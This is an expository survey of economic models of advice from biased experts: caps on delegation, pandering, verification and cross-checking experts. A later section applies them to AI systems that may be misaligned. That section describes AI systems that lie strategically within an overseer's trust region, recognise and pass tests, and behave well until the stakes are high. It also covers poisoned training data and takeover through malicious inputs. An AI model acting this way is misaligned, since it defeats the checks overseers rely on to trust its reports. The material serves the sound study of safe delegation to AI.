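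She gains from the weak expert's extra recommendations only if pβ is greater than k, where p is the probability that his signal is right, β is the probability of good news for a plant that will succeed, and k is the cost of starting. Here pβ is only 0.45, too low for her to gain. The news is barely precise enough to justify cancelling, so it saves her too little to make up for the worse advice. If the news were good for more than about 89% of the plants that will succeed, she would be better off with it than without it, and perfect news would raise her payoff to 0.076.

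In this example, she could avoid the damage by handing the decision to a manager who is known to mind failure less and would carry on despite bad news. Liu and Sanyal suggest that this may explain why governments sometimes put apparently stubborn officials in charge of reforms. When weak experts are better informed, the principal may want them to recommend action more often, and may then prefer a manager who is quick to cancel. More precise news is therefore not always better for her, because it makes weak experts more cautious again. In one of their simulations, where weak experts are right 70% of the time, her payoff is highest when the news is still imperfect.

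The main results assume that starting a project costs more than half of what success brings in. If the cost is lower, the principal may start every project and use the advice only when deciding whether to cancel, though early news still hurts her in one example. The distortion shrinks if experts also care about the outcome, and the results change considerably if experts do not know how competent they are. If the principal always learned the truth eventually, even about projects she cancelled or never started, both kinds of expert would report their signals honestly and early news could not hurt her.

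## Fixing in advance how much discretion the expert has

Several of the problems so far arise because the principal cannot resist using what she learns once the expert has spoken. One remedy is for her to decide beforehand which of his recommendations she will accept. The head of the company might let her consultant build any plant up to a certain size without asking her again. Economists call the decisions she permits the *delegation set*, and an upper limit on them a *cap*. If he wants a larger plant than the cap allows, he gets one of the maximum size, so his recommendation is partially overridden.

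### Following the expert up to a cap

In the Crawford–Sobel example, where s is the best size for the plant and the consultant's bias b is 0.1, the principal's expected loss is about 0.031 when she relies on unchecked advice. If she lets him build whatever he likes, including sizes slightly above 1, he builds s + 0.1 and her loss is always 0.1², or 0.010.

A cap does a little better. With a cap of c, he builds s + b when s is below c − b, and c otherwise. Her expected loss is

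b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term comes from the sites where he gets the size he wants, and the second from those where the cap binds. The total is smallest when (1 − c)² = b², so the best cap is 1 − b and her loss is b² − 4b³/3. With a bias of 0.1, she should follow him up to 0.9 and override him above that, for a loss of about 0.0087.

This cap binds at sites whose best size is between 0.8 and 1. These average 0.9, so she has no reason to regret the override. Below the cap, she must commit to accepting his requests. When he asks for 0.6, she knows that the best size is 0.5 and would like to reduce the plant to that size. If he expected her to do so, he would ask for more, and his reports would become vague again. He also gains from her restraint, since his expected loss falls from 0.041 with unchecked advice to 0.003.

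| Bias b | Her loss with unchecked advice | Her loss if he decides freely | Best cap | Her loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.075 |

Dessein (2002) showed that delegation beats communication when the bias is small, in models with a continuous range of actions like this one. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, explain why. When the principal keeps the decision, she corrects for the bias, so her choices are right on average but rest on vague information. When she delegates, the expert uses everything he knows, but his choices are all too high. A small bias does little harm to his choices but makes his reports much vaguer. In this example, letting the expert choose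 freely is better for the principal than unchecked advice until the bias reaches about 0.29. A cap is worth having until the bias reaches 0.5, twice the level at which unchecked advice becomes worthless.

She sets the cap knowing the expert's bias exactly, whereas the trust regions in the next section limit what she accepts because she is unsure whether he is misaligned.

### When a simple cap is the best rule

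She could also forbid some sizes in the middle of the range. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) traces the research on when this would help. Holmström (1977) introduced the delegation problem and proved that the best set of sizes to allow is an unbroken interval when the state is uniformly distributed, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant.

To see why, suppose she leaves a gap by forbidding sizes between 0.4 and 0.6. A consultant who wants 0.45 will build 0.4, which is closer to her ideal of 0.35. But one who wants 0.55 will build 0.6, which is further from her ideal of 0.45. In general, shifting the size by d changes her error from b to either b − d or b + d. If the two are equally likely, the gap raises her average loss from b² to b² + d².

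The gap can help if low states are much more common than high ones, because it then pushes the expert down more often than up. Ball and Gao give the condition that rules this out when the bias is a constant b: f′/f must stay above −1/b everywhere, where f is the density of the state. This means the density must never fall so steeply that, at that rate, it would shrink by a factor of about 2.7 over a distance equal to the bias. The smaller the bias, the easier this condition is to satisfy.

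A cap can also be the wrong rule when the bias varies with the state. Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that if the bias varies steeply enough, the principal should allow only two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) let the bias vary in any way, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be best under quadratic losses, and determined when delegation has any value. A principal who knows only that her expert leans towards large plants therefore can't be sure that a cap is her best rule, though she can still work out whether a particular cap is better than deciding alone.

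### Adding a check above the threshold

A cap applies equally to every site, including those that warrant a larger plant. If the principal can verify what the consultant knows, she can let him ask for an exception. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, call this a *threshold with an escape clause*. The expert either chooses an action below the threshold or requests verification, in which case he gets the efficient action.

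With a constant bias, she loses about the same amount from discretion at almost every site, so she would want to check either nearly all of them or none. Suppose instead that he wants every plant to be 25% larger than her ideal, and that a check reveals the best size exactly but costs her 0.01. Her best threshold is then 0.5. If the best size is below 0.4, he builds the plant he wants. If it is between 0.4 and 0.5, he settles for 0.5, since a check would get him a smaller plant. Above 0.5, he asks for a check and gets the size that is best for her.

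She ends up checking half of the sites. Her expected loss is 0.0067, of which 0.005 comes from checking. Without checks, her best cap would be 0.83 and her loss would be 0.0093. The consultant decides when she checks, but he won't ask for too many checks because a request is worthwhile for him only when the threshold is well below what he wants.

Halac and Yared prove that this design is optimal if the cost of verification is low enough. At higher costs, the principal may do better to verify only intermediate actions, leaving low and high actions unchecked. This exception requires an unusually strong form of commitment, in which she can bind herself to inefficient decisions even after choosing whether to verify and seeing the result. Without it, she never needs anything more elaborate than the threshold with an escape clause, however much verification costs. In the example, offering checks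 is better than the plain cap only if each check costs less than about 0.016.

### What the power to override does to effort

In these examples, the expert already knows the state. If he has to find it out, he will work harder when he expects his findings to affect the decision, so he has less reason to investigate if he expects the principal to overrule him. Ball and Gao credit Aghion and Tirole (1997) with the observation that discretion can encourage an expert to gather information.

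In Ball and Gao's model, the expert chooses the probability e that he learns the state, and otherwise learns nothing. He raises e until the marginal cost of effort equals his gain from being informed. Suppose that in the plant example with a bias of 0.1, effort costs him 0.1e². Without any findings, he would build 0.6, which is 0.1 above the average best size, and lose 0.083 on average. If he could build whatever he liked, learning the state would eliminate this loss, so he would choose e = 0.42. The cap of 0.9 lowers e only to 0.40. But if the principal overruled everything above 0.6, information would be worth half as much to him as under free choice, and e would fall to 0.21.

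This gives her a reason to forbid some sizes in the middle after all. If she keeps the cap at 0.9 and also forbids everything from just above 0.4 to just above 0.8, an expert who has learned nothing can no longer build 0.6 and has to settle for 0.4. Ignorance is now worse for him, so he raises e to 0.58. If he learns the state, the gap sometimes makes him build the wrong size, which adds 0.005 to her expected loss in that case. Her expected loss still falls from 0.059 to 0.048.

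The gap does not hurt her when he fails to learn the state, because 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from her preferred guess of 0.5. An unbiased expert would have guessed 0.5, so any gap that pushed him away from that guess would hurt her as well as him. Ball and Gao show that for a range of effort costs, she therefore prefers an expert with a small bias to one with none. They also show that the best delegation set always has such a gap when the bias is small enough. With a large bias, an interval can be best again, because the cap is then so low that it excludes what he would choose if he learned nothing.

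### An expert who recommends what will be approved

The power to override can also distort what an expert recommends, even if he agrees with the principal about which option is best. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an expert who compares several projects for a principal who may reject them all. Their introductory example can be applied to a consultant comparing two building sites for a client. The first site is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the second is worth 4 or 6. The consultant knows both values, and each site is worth as much to him as to the client. They disagree only about building nothing, which is worth 5.25 to her and nothing to him.

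Suppose the consultant always recommended the better site. If he recommended the first, she would know that it was worth 7 and would build there. If he recommended the second, she would learn only that the first was worth 1. The second would still be worth 5 on average, which is less than 5.25, so she would veto it. If he foresaw this, he would never recommend the second site.

In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the decision-maker always accepts the first site when the expert recommends it, but accepts the second only a quarter of the time. The expert recommends the better site except when the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 4. He then recommends the first 40% of the time, though both of them would rather have the second, which Che and colleagues call *pandering*. Pandering makes his recommendation of the second site more credible, because he now recommends it less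 often when it is worth only 4. Its average value when he recommends it rises to 5.25, just enough to make her willing to accept it.

The decision maker earns 5.70 on average. If she gave up her veto, the expert would always choose the better site and she would earn 6. The veto does more harm as the value of building nothing rises from 5 to 5.5. Her payoff falls from 6 to 5.5 over that range, because the expert has to pander more to be believed. Beyond 5.5, she rejects everything he recommends.

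The decision maker can do slightly better than full delegation by committing to the acceptance probabilities she already uses in equilibrium. The expert then doesn't need to pander to keep his advice credible, so he can name the better site, and she earns 6.09. The paper gives this payoff as 6.6, but 6.6 is the value of building nothing at which the rule stops being worthwhile. The commitment requires her to accept the second site a quarter of the time, even though she would now rather reject it.

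The first site has the lower average value, 4 compared with 5, but he panders towards it because it looks better when he recommends it. Che and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a continuous range of values, under a condition on how the two options compare. They also prove that full delegation is better than keeping the veto whenever the veto leads to pandering. In their general model, even the best rule she could commit to usually leaves some pandering. She can implement that rule by handing the decision to a suitably chosen intermediary, much as the government in Liu and Sanyal's model gains from a stubborn official.

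### An expert who changes what he investigates

*Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025) shows that keeping the power to override an expert can be harmful even when the principal sees everything the expert finds. In the paper's model, an expert investigates which of two states is true and then makes the decision. One source can prove the first state and the other can prove the second, but proof takes an unpredictable time to arrive and delay hurts both parties. The principal sees every result as it arrives. She either leaves the expert alone or keeps the right to step in and decide at any time.

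Suppose a plant is either good or bad, and the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Whether or not the plant is good, the consultant gains an extra 0.1 if it is built, and the person he advises gains an extra 0.1 if it is not. Both discount the future at twice the rate at which proof would arrive from the right source. Left alone, the consultant looks for evidence against whatever he currently thinks more likely. Under the model's formulas, he looks for proof that the plant is good if he thinks the chance that it is good is below 47%, and for proof that it is bad if he thinks the chance is higher.

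The longer the expert looks for good news without finding proof that the plant would be good, the less likely a good plant becomes. He stops and decides not to build when the probability falls to 33%, but the person he advises would rather stop at 37%. If she keeps the right to step in, she will stop him at 37%. Looking for good news is then worth less to him, so he does it only when the probability starts below 44%. When it starts between 44% and 47%, he now looks for bad news, although she would prefer him to look for good news.

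At a starting probability of 40%, the right to intervene saves time, which raises her expected payoff from 0.29 to 0.31, but at 46% it lowers her payoff from 0.24 to 0.22. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova prove that this trade-off exists only when the two parties have similar interests. If they disagree by more than a certain amount, she would step in only where the change of source no longer matters, so keeping the right to intervene never hurts her.

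They compare only these two arrangements. A principal who could tell the expert which source to study would avoid this problem, but she may not know enough to do that.

### When she should tie her own hands

The case for delegation is weaker if the principal can only accept or reject a proposal. Garfagnini and colleagues find that when she has no information of her own, delegating to the expert and listening to him lead to the same decisions, as long as she is willing to follow his advice at all. With only two possible decisions, the expert cannot exaggerate by degrees, so his advice is no vaguer when she keeps control of the decision.

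Suppose a decision-maker is considering whether to build a plant, and a consultant advises her. 40% of plants are good. A good plant earns her 1 and a bad one loses her 1. The consultant shares these gains and losses but also gets a bonus of 0.5 from a good plant. He sees a score s between 0 and 1, with density 2s for good plants and 2(1 − s) for bad ones. She would build on scores above 0.6 if she could see them, but he recommends building on scores above 0.5. She earns 0.15 whether she follows his recommendation or hands him the decision, compared with 0.16 if she saw the scores. With a bonus above 5, he would recommend so many bad plants that she would ignore him and build nothing. She would then break even by keeping the decision but lose money by delegating it.

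The principal has a further reason to keep the final say in such cases if she has information of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues consider a principal whose signal is as informative as the expert's and who can hand over the decision after seeing it. She does so only when her signal is middling, and the expert infers this when she asks him to decide. She could get the same result by keeping the decision and following his recommendation whenever her signal is middling. If he can also say how strongly he recommends the project, she does strictly better by keeping the decision than by delegating it. Requiring both of them to approve is worse than either arrangement, because he recommends more freely when he knows she also has to agree.

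Even this principal may gain from a narrower commitment to ignore some of what she knows. The expert then has to be more careful about what he recommends, because she will correct fewer of his mistakes. Garfagnini and colleagues find that such a commitment can improve decisions, although it wastes some of her information.

A principal therefore gains most from binding herself when the expert's bias is small compared with her own uncertainty, and either the decision is a matter of degree or the expert must choose among several options. The case is stronger if he has to work to become informed, and weaker if she has good information or can check him easily. She also needs someone who can hold her to the rule when she knows that a plant is slightly too large and could still reduce its size.

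## Using advice from an expert who may be misaligned

The caps in the previous section work because the principal knows the direction and size of her expert's bias. With an AI system, she may know neither. She may think it probably reports honestly but not know what it would do if it were dishonest. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how she should use its advice then.

In their model, the expert gives a probability for each possible state. With a known probability a, the *alignment probability*, he is aligned and reports what he believes. Otherwise he is misaligned and may report anything. The principal chooses a rule for turning reports into decisions, and she judges each rule by

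a × (her expected payoff if he reports truthfully) + (1 − a) × (her lowest expected payoff under any way of misreporting).

The second term treats a misaligned expert as an enemy who knows her rule. Dworczak and Smolin use this worst case because she cannot rule out any particular output. They do not claim that misaligned AI systems set out to hurt their users.

### The trust region

They prove that any optimal rule is equivalent to one with a *trust region*, a set of reported beliefs that she accepts as reported. If a report lies inside the region, she combines it with her own information and acts on the result. Otherwise, she replaces it with the closest safe belief inside the region and acts as if the expert had reported that.

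A misaligned expert can send any report, so the harm he can do depends only on the set of responses the decision maker is willing to make, not on which report leads to which response. Once she has chosen that set, she may as well answer each report with the response from it that would be best if the report were true.

This is also why payoffs determine which safe belief is "closest". The distance from a report to a substitute, which mathematicians call a *Bregman distance*, is the payoff she would lose by acting on the substitute if the report were true. Suppose demand for a plant may be weak, strong in the north or strong in the south, and the consultant reports probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. The plant can serve either area equally well, so only the total chance of strong demand matters, which the report puts at 95%. A substitute of 30%, 65% and 5% lowers that chance to 70%. A substitute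 of 10%, 10% and 80% lowers it only to 90%, so it leads to nearly the right plant even though it moves most of the probability from north to south. If the region contained both substitutes, she should choose the second.

The region can always be connected. If the principal is willing to build plants of size 0.3 and 0.7, for example, she can safely add 0.5. With a squared-error loss, 0.5 is better than a coin toss between 0.3 and 0.7 whether demand is strong or weak, so a misaligned expert can always do at least as much harm by recommending one of those two sizes.

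### A worked example

Suppose the best size for the plant is 1 if demand is strong and 0 if demand is weak. The principal's loss is the squared error in size, so she should build a plant whose size equals the probability of strong demand. She has no information of her own, and the probability an aligned consultant assigns to strong demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she ignores the consultant, she builds 0.5 and her loss is 0.25. If she knew he was aligned, she would follow his advice and her loss would be 0.167 on average.

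The example is symmetric, so the trust region runs from some x to 1 − x. A misaligned consultant who believes that strong demand is likely does the most harm by sending a low report, which makes her build x. One who believes it is unlikely sends a high report. Raising x slightly makes her respond too weakly to honest low reports, at a marginal cost of ax². It also limits the damage from false low reports, with a marginal saving of (1 − a)(¾ − x). Setting the two equal gives

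4ax² + 4(1 − a)x − 3(1 − a) = 0.

| Alignment probability | Trust region | Worst-case expected loss with the region | Worst-case expected loss if she believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 only | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.225 | 0.283 |
| 0.89 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.206 | 0.231 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.188 | 0.196 |
| 1.00 | 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

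At an alignment probability of 0.8, she builds 0.6 if the consultant reports 60%, but only 0.67 if he reports 95%. Believing everything he says would expose her to a greater expected loss than ignoring him. At an alignment probability of 0.5 or below, the region shrinks to her initial belief, so she ignores him.

The width of the region also depends on how often an honest expert is nearly certain. An aligned consultant who always knew the answer would report only 0 or 1. If the probability that the consultant is aligned is 0.8, she should treat a report of 0 as 0.2 and a report of 1 as 0.8. She can trust confident reports more if honest experts often have good reason to be confident.

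### Why she does not need commitment

The principal does not have to commit to this rule in advance, as she does with the best cap against a known bias. Dworczak and Smolin show that a misaligned expert can distribute his lies across reports so that following the rule is her best response to each one.

When the consultant has a 0.8 probability of being aligned, 26% of reports are honest and below 0.33, and the average belief behind them is 0.16. Another 10% are false reports below 0.33 from misaligned consultants, whose true belief averages 0.75. The average belief behind all reports below 0.33 is therefore 0.33, which is the size she builds. The misaligned consultant concentrates his false reports near 0, where 43% of reports are false, compared with almost none near 0.33. He never sends reports inside the region, so she can take those at face value.

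The result guarantees only that the rule is best against this particular pattern of lies. If the principal later becomes convinced that a misaligned expert would behave differently, she may want to depart from the rule.

### What a partial check adds

The principal can update the alignment probability by checking the expert himself. Suppose the probability starts at 0.8, and the check exposes half of misaligned experts and never fails an aligned one. An expert then passes 90% of the time. A pass raises the alignment probability to 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and widens the trust region from 0.33–0.67 to 0.25–0.75. If the expert fails, she ignores him. Her worst-case expected loss, calculated before she knows the result, falls from 0.225 to 0.210.

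This calculation assumes that the check's chance of exposing a misaligned expert does not depend on the state, his belief or his report. If the check mostly caught misaligned experts in routine cases, a pass in an important case would be weak evidence of alignment, and she would trust too wide a range of reports. A second pass raises the alignment probability to 0.94 if the two checks' errors are independent.

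### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A misaligned expert may have an obvious motive. The consultant in the opening example wants the plant built, so his low reports deserve more trust than his high ones. Dworczak and Smolin cite models by Glazer, Herrera and Perry and by Lahr and Winkelmann in which some senders are truthful and others have a fixed aim, such as making the listener as optimistic as possible. A misaligned AI system might also produce reports unrelated to the facts. In that case, the listener should shrink every report towards her initial belief, as in the earlier discussion of partial override.

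The table compares these rules in the plant example at an alignment probability of 0.8. The cap of 0.69 is the best rule if a misaligned expert always pushes for the largest plant, and shrinking is best if he reports at random.

| Her rule | Loss if a misaligned expert does the most harm he can | Loss if he always pushes for the largest plant | Loss if he reports at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the expert | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
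| Believe every report | 0.283 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| Shrink every report by a fifth towards 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.218 | 0.197 |
| Cap at 0.69, with no lower limit | 0.258 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| Trust region from 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.225 | 0.208 | 0.206 |

In this example, the trust region leaves her only about 0.01 worse off in the two milder cases, and it is the only rule using the advice that does better than ignoring the expert in the worst case. Assuming the worst case therefore seems reasonable for a system whose possible aims are unknown, though it is harder to justify for a salesman, whose aims are obvious.

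The model may be too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that an aligned expert's probabilities are accurate, so it doesn't account for an honest but overconfident system. It also assumes that alignment is independent of the state. A system that is misaligned only when the stakes are high would be more dangerous than its average alignment probability suggests.

### How much alignment is enough

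Dworczak and Smolin call the alignment probability above which advice becomes valuable the *minimal viable alignment*. Below it, a misaligned expert can lie in a way that makes every report uninformative. They prove that with N states this threshold is always between 1/N and 1/2. Its exact value depends on what the expert knows. The result assumes that the expert has a finite number of possible beliefs and that any change in the principal's belief would matter to her decision.

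The alignment probability above which advice helps can be as low as 1/N, where N is the number of options. Suppose exactly one of ten sites is suitable for the plant, all ten are equally likely, and an aligned consultant knows which it is. If the consultant is aligned with probability 0.2 and the principal builds where he recommends, she chooses the right site at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% if she guesses. A misaligned consultant cannot cancel out the honest reports because he has to spread his lies over nine wrong sites. With only two sites, he could name the wrong one just often enough to make the advice no better than a guess, at any alignment probability up to 1/2.

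The threshold for the alignment probability depends on how many distinct things the expert might have to report, not just on how many states there are. A consultant who can bring only good news or bad news needs an alignment probability above 1/2 even if the state has a thousand possible values. The threshold is also 1/2, whatever the number of states, in a symmetric example of theirs where every belief the expert might hold has an equally likely opposite.

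Advice just above the threshold may be worth very little. In the plant-size example, an expert with an alignment probability of 0.6 reduces the guaranteed loss only from 0.250 to 0.247.

### Yes-or-no decisions

If the principal has only two actions and no information of her own, partial trust is no use to her. Either she is willing to take both actions, and a misaligned expert can trigger the worse one, or she will take only one, and she ignores the expert. Randomising between the two does not help, as in the earlier build-or-not problem.

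Let G be the expected gain from building exactly when the expert's information favours it, and L the expected loss from building exactly when it does not. If she follows every recommendation, she is guaranteed aG − (1 − a)L. If she ignores them all, she gets the larger of 0 and G − L. She should therefore follow the expert only if a is above

max(L, G)/(L + G).

The introductory plant example has a gain of 4 million, a loss of 6 million and even odds. If an aligned consultant knows which plants are good, G is 2 million and L is 3 million, so the threshold is 0.6. At an alignment probability of 0.55, she should ignore him. If she can first run the check that exposes half of misaligned experts and he passes, the probability rises to 0.71 and she should follow him. The check raises her guaranteed payoff from zero to 425,000.

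Partial trust becomes useful again if she has information of her own. Dworczak and Smolin consider a doctor who decides whether to order further tests based on an interview with the patient and an AI system's reading of an X-ray. Each source gives a probability that the patient is ill. If sickness and health are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor should order tests when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. The trust region is the same as in the plant-size example. At an alignment probability of 0.8, a report of 95% from the system counts as 67%, so the doctor orders tests only if the interview alone suggests a chance of illness above 33%. With full trust in the system, the threshold would be 5%.

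If testing the sick matters more than sparing the healthy, the region moves up, because the doctor's decision is then less sensitive to differences between high probabilities. Here, even if correctly testing a sick patient is worth ten times as much as correctly sparing a healthy one the test, the region moves only from 0.326–0.674 to about 0.329–0.679.

### Deciding what to tell the system

The doctor should not tell the system what the interview revealed, because a misaligned system could use it to choose a more damaging report. But some systems cannot help without information from the person they advise. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how much information to give such systems.

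Suppose a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. A policy designer gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps and loses 1 for each patient it harms. She gives an AI system an attribute that divides patients into two groups, one with 40% of them and the other with 60%, but she doesn't know how the attribute relates to the treatment's effects. The system reports what share of each group would benefit, and she treats a group if at least half would. She can check only whether the two shares are consistent with the known total of 40%.

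At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, and an aligned system tells her so, giving her an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, the same patients would benefit, but a misaligned system claims that nobody in the smaller group would and that two-thirds of the larger group would. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report passes her check. She treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and her average payoff is −0.6.

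She can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients. To recommend treating everyone else, the system would have to claim that at least half of them would benefit, which would put the total above 40%. The best and worst payoffs are now about 0.2 and −0.2. If she weights the two by the probabilities that the system is aligned and misaligned, she should use the first attribute when the alignment probability is above 2/3 and the second when it is between 1/2 and 2/3. Below 1/2, she should give the system nothing.

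She can do better if she also knows a limit on how informative an attribute can be. Suppose the treatment helps 30% of patients and the system is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. Without such a limit, the system is worth nothing to her. But suppose she knows that an attribute might prove a patient will benefit, but can never lower the chance of benefit below 16%. She lets the system select 16% of patients. At best all of them benefit, and at worst 16% of them do, so the system is worth 0.027 to her on average. With attributes of this kind, the system can be useful even if its probability of being aligned is as low as about 0.29.

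This relies on knowing how much an attribute could reveal without knowing what it does reveal. Fudenberg and Liang assume there are enough possible attributes for the designer to find one with the limits she wants, which seems optimistic. Their best case also assumes the attribute turns out to be as useful as those limits allow, so weighting that case by the full probability of alignment overstates what an aligned system would achieve on average.

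In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer also fix the share of each group that the system treats. She can audit this share even if she cannot tell whether the system chose the right patients. In the example with 40%, a quota of 40% raises the worst payoff from −0.6 to −0.4 and leaves the best one unchanged. They find that she should first rely on the system for groups in which the treatment helps about half of patients, because her own knowledge is least useful there. As she becomes willing to accept more risk, she should also rely on it for groups whose outcomes are more predictable.

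### Delegating every decision or only some

The principal may have to decide whether to let an agent make the decision instead of only advising her. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, 2025) argue that she should weigh the agent's misalignment against its accuracy and its *reach*, meaning the options and opportunities it has that she does not.

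They find that being willing to delegate every possible decision is extremely demanding. If the agent shares her values, she must *totally trust* its beliefs, a condition they take from Dorst and co-authors. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect that too. If its values may differ from hers, she must also share its preferences between any two actions once she learns what it believes and wants. Roughly, if she and the agent disagreed about even one pair of actions, she would prefer to make that choice herself.

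Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two incorrect amounts before he decides. If he shared her values, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it, and in the second he is too cautious. On average he earns her 1.92, slightly less than she earns alone, because his better information does not fully make up for his different values.

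Reach can matter more. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each faces one randomly chosen box. Alice's box is one of three, and she earns 0.67 on average by opening only the good ones. Bob's box may be one of those three or one of two more valuable ones, which raises the average to 1.90. Alice would gain by letting him decide as long as he kept less than 1.23 for himself. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could gain even from an agent that tried to hurt her, if its worst option were better than her best one. Greater reach can also make things worse by giving a misaligned agent more harmful options.

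One of their examples does not support their conclusion. A box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Alice supposedly gains by paying a risk-averse agent $50 to decide whether to open it after he rules out one wrong value. But even an agent who shared her values could earn her only about $29 on average before the fee, by opening the box only when he had ruled out the loss. Since that is less than the $50 fee, she would do better to leave the box closed.

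Trusting someone to decide is also different from adopting their beliefs. The LessWrong post *local trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident. When she says 75%, a listener who knows her record should put the chance of rain at 70%. For any bet on rain, the listener would rather let Alice decide than decide without hearing her forecast, but would do better still to hear the forecast, correct it and then decide. That advantage depends on Alice giving the same forecasts when she knows the listener will correct them. Trusting her about rain also gives the listener no reason to trust her about share prices.

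### Where the alignment probability would come from

Dworczak and Smolin take the alignment probability as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it. A moderate overestimate can still leave the principal better off than ignoring the expert. In the plant-size example, the region for an alignment probability of 0.8 does so as long as the true probability is above 0.66. The wider region for 0.95 does so only if the true probability is above 0.77.

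A misaligned system that recognises tests can pass all of them, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives several other reasons why a system's behaviour in tests may mislead. For example, someone may have tampered with its training data, or may later take control of it through malicious inputs. The post's plan for relying on AI systems uses behavioural tests only after developers have dealt with such problems by other means. Evidence about a system's reasoning might help if the system cannot disguise it.

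The principal could also learn from experience when to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which she repeatedly chooses between deciding herself and delegating, and gradually learns which earns her more. They caution that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The simulated agents also follow fixed rules, whereas a strategic agent could behave well until it faced a decision that mattered more to it than keeping her trust.

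### Extending trust one type of task at a time

Redwood Research describes a range between treating an AI system as an adversary and relying on it for everything. People could rely fully on a system for some tasks and, for others, keep safeguards that would work even if it were misaligned. For example, if the system were trustworthy in everything except major strategic choices, humans could keep making those choices until they had a system they could trust with them. Redwood expects partial reliance to be important well before anyone relies on AI systems completely.

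This approach works well when a system's competence varies by task. A system may be reliable at reading X-rays and poor at planning treatment, and the principal can measure each separately. The approach is less convincing as protection against deliberate deception, because a strategic system's good record on less important tasks would do little to raise the probability that it is aligned on a more important one. When the principal decides which tasks to hand over first, she should therefore also consider how much harm the worst possible recommendation could do in each.

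## Checking one expert against another

Suppose the head of the company cannot telephone anyone who knows the facts but can hire a second consultant. He also wants the plant built even if it would fail, so she can learn as little from his advice alone as from the first consultant's. If both have read the same survey, which shows whether the plant would be profitable, she can still learn from them by building only when both recommend it. If the plant would fail and one consultant admits it, the other cannot get it built by lying. Both can therefore be honest in equilibrium, and in the introductory plant example she earns 2 million on average instead of nothing.

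This arrangement is fragile because a consultant who lies alone neither gains nor loses anything, and if both lie, they both get the plant.

### When a disagreement exposes a lie

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies when comparing reports gives experts a positive reason to be honest. In the model, two experts with the same interests each choose what to investigate, and everyone sees what they chose. Each then privately sees his own result and reports to the principal without hearing the other's report. If they have run the same study, their results are identical, so conflicting reports prove that someone lied. If their studies are unrelated, honest reports can also conflict, so a conflict doesn't prove that anyone lied.

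The principal does not know which expert lied, so she needs a response that hurts both whatever the study found. Atakan and colleagues prove that she always has such a response when the experts run the study they would choose if they could promise to report it honestly. The experts therefore have an interest in running the same study and making themselves easy to check.

One of their examples fits the plant once we fill in some payoffs. Demand will be in the north with probability 0.45 and otherwise in the south. A northern plant earns 2 million if demand is in the north and loses 3 million otherwise. A southern plant earns 3 million if demand is in the south and loses 7 million otherwise. The principal therefore builds in the north if she thinks the chance of northern demand is at least 60%, builds in the south if she thinks it is at most 30%, and doesn't build if her estimate is in between.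 Each consultant gets a fee of 1 for any plant, and another 1 if it is in the wrong region, because she will then hire him to correct the mistake.

A single consultant would always want to steer her to the less promising region, so she would ignore him and build nothing. Two consultants can run the same study, which puts the chance of northern demand at either 30% or 60%, and both report the result. If their reports conflict, she puts the chance at 40% and builds nothing. When the result is 30% and both tell the truth, each consultant expects a payoff of 1.3. He would expect 1.7 if she built in the north, but if he alone lies, the reports conflict and he gets nothing.

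She gains nothing from this study, since she only expects to break even at both 30% and 60%. If the consultants instead run a study that puts the chance at 20% or 80%, the same threat makes them report honestly and she earns 1 million on average. The consultants prefer the vaguer study, which is worth 1.35 to each of them rather than 1.2, but both equilibria exist.

Atakan and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the principal gains from comparing experts' reports in some equilibrium whenever the experts would gain from being able to promise honesty. If the experts could not gain from such a promise at any initial belief, she never gains from the comparison. This is the case when their interests directly oppose hers. Her best action is then always the worst one for them, so she cannot punish a lie.

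When interests are closer, two experts may reveal everything. In the Crawford–Sobel example, suppose both consultants know her ideal plant size, but one wants a plant 0.1 larger than that and the other wants one 0.05 larger. If their reports differ, she builds nothing, and neither consultant prefers that to the plant he gets by telling the truth. Her expected loss falls from 0.031 to zero. This depends on what she would believe after a lie that never happens, as in Balbuzanov's model of lie detection. She also has to keep the experts apart, because full honesty is no longer an equilibrium if they speak one after the other, a result by Krishna and Morgan that Atakan and colleagues cite.

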